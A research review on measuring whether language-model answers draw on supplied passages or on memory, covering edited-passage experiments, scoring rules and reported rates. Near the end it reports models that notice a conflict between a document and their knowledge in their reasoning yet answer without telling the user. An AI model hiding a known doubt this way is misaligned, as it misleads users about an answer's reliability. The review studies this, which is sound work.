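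When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-line statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the substitute answer rose in all 31 of their models. The median increase was 0.19, and the range was 0.01 to 0.57. To test whether length alone could cause this, they put 128 tokens of neutral text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B, but often lowered it in the Qwen3 and Ministral families, by as much as 28 and 39 percentage points respectively. Length may explain the gain in some Pythia models, but it can't explain it in general.

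They also tried filler that described the country, with the capital's name removed. As this filler grew longer, nearly all the Pythia models gave the substitute less often. This fits the explanation of the Washington Monument example, since text about Norway may make "Oslo" more likely even if the word never appears. But a list of other countries' true capitals had a similar effect, so the filler doesn't have to be about Norway.

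Editing the retrieved documents is the natural choice for labelling an existing RAG system's answers, because a newly written passage would replace the documents whose influence is being tested. New passages are better suited to studying how easily a model changes its answer. The inference check is worth using in either case, except perhaps for dates, which such a checker handled badly in tests by Abbas and colleagues.

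### How far to move the value

The share of answers that come from memory depends on how wrong the false value is, for example whether a date is off by two years or by two centuries. *ClashEval* (2024), a benchmark of more than 1,200 questions in six domains, already varied its false values from subtle to extreme. Abbas and colleagues measured how the size of the error affects this share. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

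| The experimenter moves the date by | Memory rate, Qwen2.5-7B | Memory rate, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% (3.0 to 6.8) | 8.5% (6.3 to 11.3) |
| 18 to 40 years (their default) | 8.2% (6.0 to 11.2) | 13.3% (10.4 to 16.9) |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% (12.9 to 20.3) | 17.6% (14.2 to 21.5) |

The rate at which the models appear to rely on memory rises from the smallest change to the largest, by a factor of 3.6 for the 7B model and 2.1 for the 14B model. The 14B model's rate is 1.85 times the 7B model's with small changes, but the two are almost equal with large changes. Their intervals overlap at every size of change, so the data don't firmly establish that the larger model has the higher rate.

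These intervals also leave out variation from the choice of false values, because Abbas and colleagues drew one false value for each claim and did not repeat the experiment with other draws. The intervals do cover variation from the choice of claims.

The trend probably has the same explanation as the type swaps. It is plausible that a 1977 film came out in 1979, but not that it came out in 1827. The 14B model's answers support this, since the number that gave both dates and said the passage seemed wrong rose from 43 to 140 to 193 as the distance grew. Models still accept some absurd dates. For example, Qwen2.5-7B repeated an edited passage that dated the first iPhone to 1967.

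Abbas and colleagues conclude that their protocol partly measures "resistance to contradicting evidence", and that the smallest change comes closest to measuring where an answer came from. If one has to choose, 4.6% is therefore a better estimate than 8.2% for the 7B model. Small changes can also cause mislabeling, because memory of dates is often approximate. Suppose the correct date is 1977, but a model would sometimes answer 1979 without a passage. If the passage also gives 1979, that answer is labeled "context" even when it came from memory. Such cases could account for some of the drop from 8.2% to 4.6%, and checking the closed-book probability of the substitute, as with Bergen, would show how much.

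The distance between the original and edited values can also differ from the intended one. The script treats a number as a year only if it is between 1600 and 2029, and multiplies any other number by some factor. For one published memory answer, the script had changed the start of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, and the model unsurprisingly still answered 1037. Such errors and other faults in handling numbers affected 25 decided claims on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing them changes the rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%, but the effect would be larger in a collection with more medieval history.

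### When the true answer is still in the prompt

The worst error that Abbas and colleagues report was in their own first protocol, which replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title. A page titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore have a body that gave the year as 2029. If the model answered "2016", the protocol labelled the answer "memory", although the model could have read it in the title. The question could also reveal the original value.

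They discovered the leak when people judged the answers without seeing the automatic labels. The people disagreed with the labels on 18 of 97 decidable cases, and 15 of the 18 disagreements had this cause. Between 31% and 95% of the cases originally labelled "memory" still had the true value somewhere in a title or in the question. The corrected protocol edits titles as well as bodies, and discards any example whose question contains the value. Here are the rates for the five tests that they ran both ways:

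| Question set and model | Memory rate before | Memory rate after | Before divided by after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.4% | 6.5% | 1.9 |
| ASQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7% | 8.2% | 2.3 |
| ASQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3% | 15.7% | 1.4 |
| ELI5 (long explanations), Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 4.5% | 3.3 |
| QAMPARI (lists of answers), Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2% | 2.4% | 6.8 |

Abbas and colleagues describe the inflation as roughly twofold, which is fair for ASQA. The larger factors for the other two datasets are unreliable because their corrected rates rest on only four and three memory answers. But the error goes in the same direction in every row, and a larger sample would not have removed it. The error also put all the uncorrected rates between 12% and 22%, which the researchers first mistook for a stable result across datasets.

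An answer can also leak through an entire passage that the experimenter forgot to edit. Chen and colleagues deliberately left some passages unedited to test Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a question-answering system built on T5 that takes up to 100 passages as input. When they edited every passage, FiD gave the original answer only about 2% of the time on Natural Questions. When they edited a random half of the passages containing the answer, it gave the original 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. When they left unedited only the three passages that received the most attention from FiD, it gave the original answer 69% of the time, although an average of nearly 17 of the 100 passages had contained that answer before editing. The original answers FiD gave when some passages were left unedited can't count as evidence of memory, because those answers were still in the prompt.

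Searching for the exact string won't find every leak, because a passage may use another name for the same city or write "the late seventies" for 1977. The corrected rates may therefore still be somewhat too high. Reading a hundred finished prompts by hand is probably the best way to catch the rest.

### Demonstrations and the number of passages

Many prompts contain demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the real question to teach the model the format. On Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues found a memory rate of 5.4% with no demonstrations, 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. They suggest that demonstrations make the model cite more readily, so it has more citable claims to get wrong. This explanation seems incomplete because the rate is a share of the decided claims, so extra claims would raise it only if they came from memory more often than the others did.

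Perhaps the solved examples also lead the model to give fuller answers, which it completes from memory, but nobody has tested this. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by using no examples. That isn't always practical when the answers need citations in a fixed format. An experimenter who does include examples should use the same ones throughout and report how many there were.

The number of passages mattered much less. Abbas and colleagues measured memory rates of 9.1%, 9.3%, 8.2% and 7.7% with one, three, five and ten passages, and the differences are well within chance. Chen and colleagues found a larger fall in their memorization ratio on Natural Questions, from 14.1% with one passage to 3.6% with a hundred. But they changed the number of passages in training as well as in testing, and most of the fall came from training. When they trained FiD on a hundred passages and tested it on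 one, the ratio was just 1.5%. On TriviaQA, another question set, the ratio was 34.8% with one passage in both training and testing, 8.5% with a hundred in both, and 13.3% with a hundred in training and one in testing.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to how often the training passages contained the answer. On Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained it 48.5% of the time, and a set of a hundred did 88.7% of the time. A model whose training passages often lack the answer learns to answer without them. Longpre and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained T5 on less relevant passages. Abbas and colleagues changed only the prompts of models that were already trained, so their result is compatible with Chen's. Experimenters who can't retrain the model needn't worry much about the number of passages, as long as they edit every one.

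### A checklist for Oslo and Bergen

Suppose a search program returns a page with the title "Oslo" and the text "Oslo is the capital of Norway. The city, known as Kristiania until 1925, lies at the head of the Oslofjord." A plain find-and-replace in the body turns this into a page, still with the title "Oslo", about a Bergen that was once Kristiania and lies at the head of the "Bergenfjord". Before using the page, the experimenter should do the following:

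1. Ask for Norway's capital with no passage, in the wording of the real test, and confirm that the model answers "Oslo". Then look up the probability of "Bergen". If it is above about 1%, try Trondheim.
2. Check that the substitute is plausible. Bergen is a large Norwegian city, so it passes, while Toyota would not. On a sample of facts, also run a more distant substitute, such as Lyon, to see how much the memory rate depends on this choice.
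3. Replace "Oslo" in the title, the body and every other passage in the prompt, including any captions and web addresses.
4. Look for what the replacement missed or spoiled. Here, the sentence about Kristiania and the fjord has to go, because both details identify Oslo.
5. Read the question. "What is the capital of Norway?" is fine, but a question that mentions the Oslo Accords gives the name away, and the experimenter should discard it.
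6. Give the edited passage to a person who has not seen the original and ask what it names as the capital. If the answer isn't "Bergen", rewrite the passage or drop it.
7. Run the unedited passage through the same prompt. If the model doesn't answer "Oslo" even then, a strange answer to the edited passage tells the experimenter nothing about the conflict.
8. Use the same demonstrations in both runs, and make sure that none of them mentions Norway, Oslo or Bergen.
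9. Save both versions of the full prompt, and report the rule for choosing substitutes and the number of demonstrations next to the memory rate.

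## Scoring the answer as context, memory or neither

After the model answers the question with the edited passage in its prompt, the experimenter labels the answer as context, memory or neither. This is easy if the model answers only "Oslo" or only "Bergen". But it may also answer "Trondheim", name both cities, or object that the passage looks wrong. For one model, the same published counts give a memory rate of 13%, 20% or 47%, depending on the rule for scoring such answers.

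### The memorization ratio and what it leaves out

Longpre and colleagues compared each of T5's answers with the original answer and with the substitute. They used exact match, which ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires identical text. Every answer that matched neither value went into a category named "other". They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitute answers, the memorization ratio is

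M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The memory rates that Abbas and colleagues report are the same ratio under another name.

The denominator leaves out "other" answers, so the ratio can rise even when the number of memory answers stays the same. Suppose a model gives the memory answer 10 times in 100, the substitute 70 times and something else 20 times. The ratio is 10/80, or 12.5%. If clumsier passages lead the same model to give the memory answer 10 times, the substitute 40 times and something else 50 times, the ratio rises to 10/50, or 20%.

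The "other" category was large in the original experiments. On Natural Questions, T5 gave the original answer at most 20% of the time and the substitute rarely more than 50%, so the memorization ratio usually left out at least 30% of the answers. Longpre and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa that can only copy a stretch of text from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero because the edit had removed the original answer from the passage. But at least 15% of its answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, and on news articles 27% matched neither. A near-zero ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model read the passage correctly.

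Leaving out the "other" answers is a bigger problem because they aren't a random sample. When T5 gave one, it had been more confident on the unedited passage than on the edited one in 77% to 87% of cases, compared with 52% to 70% when it gave the substitute. The evidence is even clearer in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which gave eight models a document with a false answer and left out the 994 of 4,799 responses that matched neither value. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, they gave the document's answer about 98% of the time. By subtraction, roughly 30% of the responses to the other prompts must have matched neither value. The conflict produces most of these answers, so leaving them out removes part of what the experiment set out to measure.

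### Matching the text or comparing probabilities

Most studies let the model write freely and then search its answer for the two values. Tighidet et al. and Fouilhé et al. both stop the model after ten tokens. Fouilhé et al. also apply the probability comparison that can detect weak knowledge to these conflict prompts. They compare the log-probabilities of " Oslo" and " Bergen" as continuations of the prompt and assign the label according to which is higher, so the model doesn't need to write an answer.

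This comparison avoids cases where a generated response reaches its token limit before giving the name, for example because it starts with a polite introduction. But it always chooses between the context answer and the memory answer, even when the model would give neither. Suppose the model gives "Trondheim" a probability of 60%, "Oslo" (the memory answer) 3% and "Bergen" (the context answer) 2%. In free generation it would answer "Trondheim", which would be labelled "undetermined". The comparison labels the same case "memory" because of a one-point difference between two answers that the model would almost never give. It also can't detect an answer that names both cities, because it measures only what would come directly after the prompt.

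Fouilhé and colleagues report that the two methods' memory rates correlate at about 0.98 and their context rates at only about 0.73. They attribute the gap mainly to third answers. The forced choice has no category for these, and its two rates must add up to 100%, so it counts each one as either context or memory. It probably counts most of them as context, because the memory rates wouldn't agree so well if it counted most as memory. The correlation fell further when the prompt contained filler text, because the models then gave more third answers.

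Comparing probabilities is a good way to check a memory rate, at least on short factual questions like these, but a poor way to measure how often a model follows the passage. It also requires access to these probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their most capable models.

Luo and colleagues use multiple-choice questions and ask for a justification of two to four sentences, followed by a final line with the letter of the chosen option. The letter is easy to score, and the justification records any doubts or objections the model raises. But asking for a justification may prompt some of those objections, so this format could overstate how often models raise them in ordinary use.

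### How string matching goes wrong

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the "other" answers that T5 gave under the corpus rule, which replaces an answer with another of the same type. Three (7.5%) were the original answer in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five (12.5%) were rewordings of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Exact match therefore missed a clear source for a fifth of the answers in this sample.

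A list of alternative names fixes much of this, but both the true answer and the substitute need one. Fouilhé and colleagues describe matching answers against the aliases of the true capital and against the substitute, but don't mention aliases for the substitute. If the substitute is "Washington, D.C." and the model answers "Washington", a rule like that would count the answer as neither. It would still accept any common name for the true capital, so the memorization ratio would be too high.

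Searching for a value anywhere in the answer, rather than requiring an exact match, creates false matches, such as "1982" inside "1982-83". Abbas and colleagues also found that their script could split "4,000" at the comma and take "000" as the value, which would match any answer with a round number of thousands. These faults barely changed their overall rate, but they could matter in a collection with many prices or populations.

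A simple search for the false value can mislabel answers that negate it. It labels "Bergen is not the capital of Norway" as "context" because the sentence contains "Bergen", although the answer contradicts the passage. Jeripity Venkata's rule accepts the false value only if the answer doesn't negate it. A script can catch "not", but it will probably miss "I doubt that it's Bergen".

Stopping the model after ten tokens can also hide a mixed answer. If an answer begins "Bergen, although most other sources give the capital as Oslo", the cutoff falls around "capital", so Bergen is the only city left and the answer is scored as "context". If it begins "The capital of Norway, according to the passage you provided, is", the scored text contains no city. Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge that ten tokens are too few to test reasoning models under the conditions those models were built for. They kept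 the limit so that it would be the same for all 31 models.

### Answers that fit neither label

Even with better matching, many answers could not be attributed to context or memory alone. The table shows how a simple search for the two city names scores these answers.

| The model answers | The search finds | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| "Trondheim" | neither value | a third value |
| "I can't tell from this passage" | neither value | a refusal |
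| "Possibly Bergen" | the substitute | a hedge, which the search labels "context" |
| "Bergen or Oslo" | both values | a mixed answer |
| "The passage gives Bergen, but this looks like a mistake for Oslo" | both values | a conflict-flagged answer |

Third values have several causes. In 19 of the 40 answers that Longpre and colleagues read, T5 made up a value that wasn't in the passage. For example, when the passage was edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". In another seven answers it copied an unrelated part of the passage, and in five it found a different correct answer. A value that neither appears in the prompt nor could be calculated from it must have come from the model's weights, even though it isn't the memory answer. Checking whether each third value appears in the prompt is an easy way to separate misreadings from inventions.

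Studies rarely report refusals and hedges separately. Jeripity Venkata puts hedges, multiple answers and newly invented answers into one category. This category ranged from 22% of responses for Llama 4 Maverick to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on obscure subjects, but the figures don't distinguish whether Gemini was more cautious than Llama or invented more answers.

Conflict-flagged answers should have their own category, because they use both sources and point out that the two disagree. Abbas and colleagues require both values and an objection, because two values alone may only reflect confusion, and an objection without the original value doesn't show what the model memorized. They found objections with a list of typical phrases that they wrote after reading Qwen2.5-14B's answers, so it may miss objections that other models phrase differently. But the large difference between models doesn't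 depend on the list, since 58% of Qwen2.5-14B's undecided answers contained both values, against 16% for Qwen2.5-7B.

In their published example, the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029. The model repeated that date and added that it seemed unusually high and might be an error. The quoted part of the answer never gives the real year, so unless the omitted part gives it, the answer doesn't meet their own definition.

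### Memory rates for six models

Abbas and colleagues report the most useful memory rates for answers with citations, although their paper is still a preprint. The rates below are for factual questions with the default change of date.

| Model | Memory answers / decided answers | Memory rate (95% interval) | Conflict-flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 / 498 | 1.2% (0.6 to 2.6) | 0 |
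| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 / 417 | 6.5% (4.5 to 9.3) | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 / 456 | 8.3% (6.1 to 11.2) | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 426 | 8.2% (6.0 to 11.2) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 / 420 | 13.3% (10.4 to 16.9) | 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 446 | 15.7% (12.6 to 19.4) | 5 |

The two smallest Qwen models clearly have lower rates than the largest one, but the intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

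Abbas and colleagues contrast these rates with the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported in 2025 for a large commercial model, but the two sets of rates measure different things. Wallat and colleagues inserted a statement the model had already written into a passage that gave no evidence for it, then checked whether the model cited the passage. Their rates show how often the model attached an unsupported citation, and the highest came from a test designed to provoke this.

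### How one model gets three memory rates

In the table, Qwen2.5-14B's 420 decided answers include its 140 conflict-flagged ones. Abbas and colleagues count those 140 as context because each one reports the value in the passages, which gives a memory rate of 56/420, or 13.3%. They note that leaving the 140 out would give 56/280, or 20.0%. Counting them as memory would give (56 + 140)/420, or 46.7%, a figure that isn't in their paper but follows from their counts.

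Another of their tables, on how often answers carry citations, confirms these numbers. It lists 56 memory answers and 224 context answers for this model, a total of 280, which is 140 fewer than the 420 decided answers. The table also lists one fewer than the decided answers for Qwen2.5-7B and five fewer for Llama-3.1-8B, which matches the number of conflict-flagged answers each of those models gave.

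The choice of scoring rule also changes which model has the highest memory rate. Under the published rule, Llama-3.1-8B has a higher rate than every Qwen model, including one almost twice its size, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that a model's family matters at least as much as its size. Without the conflict-flagged answers, Llama's rate would be 15.9% (70/441) and Qwen2.5-14B's would be 20.0%. The two models' intervals overlap even under the published rule, so their order is weak evidence for that conclusion. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence, since conflict-flagged answers hardly affect either model.

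The undetermined answers add more uncertainty. The 140 conflict-flagged answers were 25.7% of Qwen2.5-14B's records, so there were about 545 records. About 125 of these (23%) were undetermined, which is within the 19% to 24% that the paper gives for its models. If each undetermined answer came from either context or memory alone, the true rate must lie between the rate with all 125 counted as context and the rate with all 125 counted as memory. The table gives both limits, calculated from the published counts, for each way of treating the conflict-flagged answers.

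| The 140 conflict-flagged answers count as | Undetermined answers left out | All 125 came from context | All 125 came from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| context | 13.3% | 10.3% | 33.2% |
| nothing (left out) | 20.0% | 13.8% | 44.7% |
| memory | 46.7% | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The true value is very unlikely to be at either end of this range, because the undetermined answers surely come from a mixture of sources. But the published interval of 10.4% to 16.9% covers only chance variation from the choice of claims, and the uncertainty from scoring is several times as large.

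None of the three rules is simply correct, because an answer that mentions the conflict has two sources, the context and memory. It is clearer to report that the memory answer appeared in 46.7% of the decided answers and the substitute in 86.7%. These shares add up to more than 100% because 140 answers contained both. However, 46.7% would be far too high as an estimate of how many citations mislead readers, because a reader who sees the objection has been warned.

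Smaller edits make the choice of rule less important because Qwen2.5-14B produces objections to them less often (in 7.9% of its records with the smallest change). Impossible dates alone don't explain the objections. The script never produced a year after 2029, which appeared in 20% of the flagged cases and 15.8% of all cases, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What human readers thought of the labels

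Abbas and colleagues asked three graduate students, none of them an author, to judge the same 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. The students saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not the automatic label or which value was in dispute. This was after the researchers had fixed the leak of true values through page titles. The students' majority view agreed with the automatic label on 82.8% of the 116 items that had one, with a kappa of 0.658. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.)

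The students agreed with the labels 76.9% to 81.7% of the time and with each other 74.8% to 81.4% of the time. Abbas and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the labels are closer to the consensus than any single student is, because they compare the labels with the majority but the students only with one another. If each student chose between two labels, the agreement between students implies that a student agreed with the majority about 89% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is automatic, since each student has a vote in the majority, so a fair comparison would test each student against the other two.

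The students' majority choice differed from the automatic label on 20 items. On 18 of them, the label was "context" and the students chose "memory". In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues think the students mistook plainly false answers for the model's own errors. That may explain the other three, but in the 15 cases the students had a good reason to choose "memory", because an objection to the passage is evidence that the model remembered something else.

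These disagreements matter more than the 82.8% agreement suggests, because the sample had roughly equal numbers of each label and the full data did not. The reported kappa is consistent with a sample of 56 memory and 60 context labels, in which case the students would have changed 2 of the memory labels and 18 (30%) of the context labels. At the same rates, the full set of 420 decided answers would contain about 163 memory answers, or 39%, three times the published rate. This estimate assumes that the 60 context labels were a random sample of the context answers. It applies only to Qwen2.5-14B, since the other five models gave almost no conflict-flagged answers and nobody checked their labels after the correction.

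### Models that weigh both answers

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and these steps often mention both the value from the prompt and the value from memory. In Jeripity Venkata's study, a document claimed that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki had co-discovered a comet and taught guitar, then added that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician. The study recorded this as following the document. When the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge, the model gave the same facts and rejected the claim. A search of the full text would have found evidence for both sources each time.

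This was typical of the 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. On a similarity scale where unrelated questions scored 0.14, the reasoning behind opposite answers scored 0.78 and the reasoning behind matching answers scored 0.82. The change in answers isn't surprising, since the prompts gave different instructions. But because the reasoning changed so little, the label should come from the final answer. The experimenter can use the reasoning separately to check whether the model noticed the conflict.

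A model can also notice a conflict without telling the user about it. Luo and colleagues gave false documents to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and used another model to judge whether the responses flagged the conflict. In the multiple-choice test, about a third of the responses did. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged it noticeably more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, while Claude flagged it more often in the justification.

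Every model was more likely to keep its memory answer when it flagged the conflict. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure "silent adoption", in which the model follows the false document without comment. Gemini and Qwen also showed a fair amount of "flagged adoption", in which the model points out the conflict but still chooses the document's answer. The label "context" covers both, although only flagged adoption gives the user a reason to check the answer.

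Models are also less likely to flag a conflict when the document is more believable. When Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the documents in realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all the claims they had rated as impossible, but only about a quarter of those they had rated as fully plausible. Experiments with absurd substitutes will therefore overstate how often models would flag a conflict with an ordinary outdated document.

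AI agents, which search the web and run programs over many steps, have the same problem. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had one judge read everything before an agent's final message to see whether the agent had recognised a conflict, and another read only the final message to see whether it admitted any uncertainty. Some of the more accurate agents recognised conflicts in the earlier steps, then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any doubt. Three people who labelled samples of 50 agreed on 85.3% of the final messages but only 76.0% of the earlier steps. The samples are small, but an admission in a final message is probably easier to recognise than a moment of doubt in a long record.

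*Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports similar evidence from models given two incompatible instructions. The models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of responses when asked about it directly, but in only 22% of ordinary answers. Another 36% of ordinary answers mentioned some tension without saying that the instructions were incompatible. Memory wasn't one of the conflicting sources, so these percentages don't apply to conflicts between prompt and memory. But the results are another reason not to treat a model's silence as proof that it failed to detect the conflict.

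### What to report

A memory rate should come with the number of answers in every category, as a share of all records. For Qwen2.5-14B, the published figures allow this reconstruction:

| The answer contains | Records | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| only the memory answer | 56 | 10.3% |
| only the substitute answer | 224 | 41.1% |
| both values and an objection | 140 | 25.7% |
| both values, no objection found | about 14 | 2.6% |
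| neither value | about 111 | 20.4% |

The last two rows are estimates. They assume that the 58% of undecided answers that gave both values is a share of all 265 answers that were undecided before Abbas and colleagues separated out the conflict-flagged ones. Readers can use counts like these to calculate the memorization ratio under whichever rule suits their question. Researchers who can examine the individual answers should also divide the last row into refusals, third values that appear in the prompt, and third values that don't.

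The source label and whether the model disclosed the conflict belong in separate columns. If a model answers "Oslo" and cites a passage that says "Bergen", the source is memory whether or not the model mentions the disagreement, but the answer misleads the reader only if the model doesn't mention it.

The report should also state the token limit, the aliases for both values and how negation is treated. It also helps to apply the same scoring rule to answers to the unedited passages. If 5% of those answers match no known value, then about 5% of the undetermined answers in the conflict test could be ordinary scoring failures, and the rest need another explanation.

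For the human check, it is better to sample randomly from each category than from the decided answers alone, because the script is most likely to have missed something in the undetermined answers. The annotators should be able to choose "both" and "can't tell". Without a "both" option, they have to put an answer that reports Bergen and objects to it under one source, and their disagreement with the script may reflect only the choices they had.

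## What a single label proves about a single answer

When a passage is edited to give Bergen instead of Oslo and the model answers "Bergen", the label "context" is good evidence that this answer came from the passage. But users see unedited passages, so most readers of the label want to know where the answer "Oslo" came from when the passage gave Oslo. One edited run is not enough to show that.

It is easy to mistake a label on the answer to a contradictory prompt for a label on the model's ordinary answer. Tighidet and colleagues state their labelling rule only for prompts that contradict the model, where it is sound. Abbas and colleagues also label the answer that follows the edit, but their abstract presents the result as the share of citable claims that "derive from parametric memory", which sounds like a fact about a system's ordinary answers.

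### Four runs of one question

To see how much a label proves, an experimenter can ask for Norway's capital in four separate conversations, one with no passage, one with an unrelated passage (say, on the history of the piano), one with the original passage and one with the edited passage. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense used all four conditions to grade 15 systems in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). The same runs also show which sources could have produced an answer. In the table, "other" means any other answer, including a refusal.

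| No passage | Unrelated passage | Original passage | Edited passage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Bergen | "Bergen" came from context. Either source could have produced "Oslo" in the original run. |
| Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | The edited run's "Oslo" came from memory. Either source could have produced it in the original run. |
| Oslo | other | Oslo | Bergen | Recall seems to fail when the prompt contains a passage, so the original "Oslo" probably came from context. |
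| other | other | Oslo | Bergen | The model probably didn't know the capital, so the original "Oslo" came from context. |
| other | other | Oslo | Oslo | The true answer may have leaked into the edited prompt. If not, the text about Norway probably helped the model recall it. |
| Oslo | Oslo | other | any | The model failed on the original passage too, so the edited run says little about the conflict. |

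The fourth row includes "probably" because a model can know a fact and still fail to recall it without the document. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) ran 1,386 benchmark questions without their documents and classed 1,131 as unknown to the model. It calls this classification "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge".

### When either source would have been enough

In the first two rows, the original answer is overdetermined, meaning that two causes were present and either alone could have produced "Oslo". Comparing the answer with the passage doesn't show which one did. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the sentences of an answer into contextual and parametric by their similarity to the supplied text. That rule would always count an overdetermined "Oslo" as contextual.

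Deleting the passage doesn't help much either. The model still answers "Oslo", but this only shows that memory can replace the passage. The passage may still have influenced the answer while it was there. Abbas and colleagues measured how much the probability of an answer fell when they removed all the passages. This drop separated context answers from memory answers with an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.75 across their six models. They suspect redundancy is the reason, because a model that loses one source can often get the same value from another.

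Substitution does better because it makes the passage and the model's memory support different answers. If the model switches to "Bergen", its answer depended on the value in the passage. With greedy decoding, this means the model would have answered "Bergen" in the original situation if the passage had said Bergen. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether a RAG system's answers will update when its documents change.

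This still doesn't show that the model took "Oslo" from the original passage. A model might answer familiar questions from memory and use the passage only when the two conflict. Such a model would answer "Oslo" from memory in the original run and "Bergen" from context in the edited one.

The no-passage run shows how many answers have this problem. Qwen2.5-7B could produce about half of the disputed values without a passage, and only those answers are clearly overdetermined. Most of the other original values must have come from the passage, unless the model knew them but didn't produce them when asked the closed-book question.

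### Carrying a label back to the original passage

Labeling an overdetermined answer requires assuming that the edit changes the value in the passage but not how the model chooses its source. If that holds, a model that answered from the edited passage also answered from the original, and a model that answered from memory after the edit also did so before it. The assumption is reasonable for a small, plausible edit, but it can fail.

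Suppose a model compares every passage with its memory. When the original passage gives Oslo, the model takes its answer from the passage. When the edited passage gives Bergen, the model answers "Oslo" from memory. The label "memory" is then correct for the edited run but not for the original one. Qwen2.5-14B gave many answers that flagged a conflict, which suggests that models can make such comparisons.

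Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use a passage and still not give the edited answer. They reply that their human judges mostly erred in the other direction, calling answers "memory" when the protocol called them "context". But the judges saw only the edited passages, so their verdicts can't show whether a label also holds for the original passage.

The strangeness of the edit can also change whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the memory rate was about 12 percentage points higher with the most distant false dates than with the nearest ones. The original answers were the same in both tests, and a later edit can't affect where an earlier answer came from. So for roughly 12% of the claims, one of the two edits must have given the wrong label for the original answer. This figure is approximate because the decided claims differ slightly between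 the two tests. This dependence on the edit is the basis for the objection that conflict designs measure how models resolve conflicts between prompt and memory, not where their answers normally come from.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model follows the passage. In a test by Jeripity Venkata, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false sentence 99.1% of the time when it saw the sentence alone, but 85.1% of the time when it had already given its own answer in the same conversation. DeepSeek V3 fell to 53.4% in the second setting. Each of the four runs therefore needs a new conversation.

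Instructions had an even larger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models in the study followed the document almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same document still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. A label therefore describes one model's answer to one prompt, and a different prompt about the same fact can get a different label.

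Trying several substitutes partly tests the assumption. If the model answers "Bergen", "Trondheim" and "Stavanger" when the passage gives those cities, it is probably using the passage for this question, and it should follow a passage that gives Oslo even more readily. Three answers of "Oslo" would be weaker evidence about the original run, because a model that uses the passage except when it contradicts memory would also give them. Context labels are therefore somewhat safer to apply to the original run than memory labels.

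### Why the test needs an unrelated passage

The no-passage run shows that the model can recall Oslo when the prompt contains only a question. The original run also contains a passage, and adding any text can make recall less likely. If the model answers "I don't know" when given a page about pianos instead, memory may have contributed little to its original answer, which was then perhaps not overdetermined. It would also be misleading to say that the model preferred the passage to its memory when it answered "Bergen", because memory may have had little influence in that run either.

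Jeripity Venkata calls this effect the suppression baseline and gives the example of a model that knows who directed *The Dark Knight* but first reads a passage about medieval poetry. Models disregard what they know in over 60% of such cases, according to Jeripity Venkata, whether or not the text is relevant. The figure comes from *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which reports it only for scientific knowledge. The same study found that models recalled facts better with irrelevant text than with conflicting text or text that supplied part of the answer.

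Their test of irrelevant text was also harder than the poetry example. For instance, they paired a question about someone's occupation with documents about other occupations. The questions were multiple choice with an "unknown" option, and the researchers kept only facts the model had already gotten right. On questions about single facts, five of the six models chose "unknown" between 48% and 81% of the time. The sixth, OpenAI's o1, chose it 6% of the time.

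When Cheng and colleagues told the models to write down what they knew before answering, the share of "unknown" answers fell below 5% for every model. So the facts were still available, and the models had probably treated the task as a reading exercise. Models might suppress their knowledge less on an open question with no "unknown" option, and newer models may behave more like o1.

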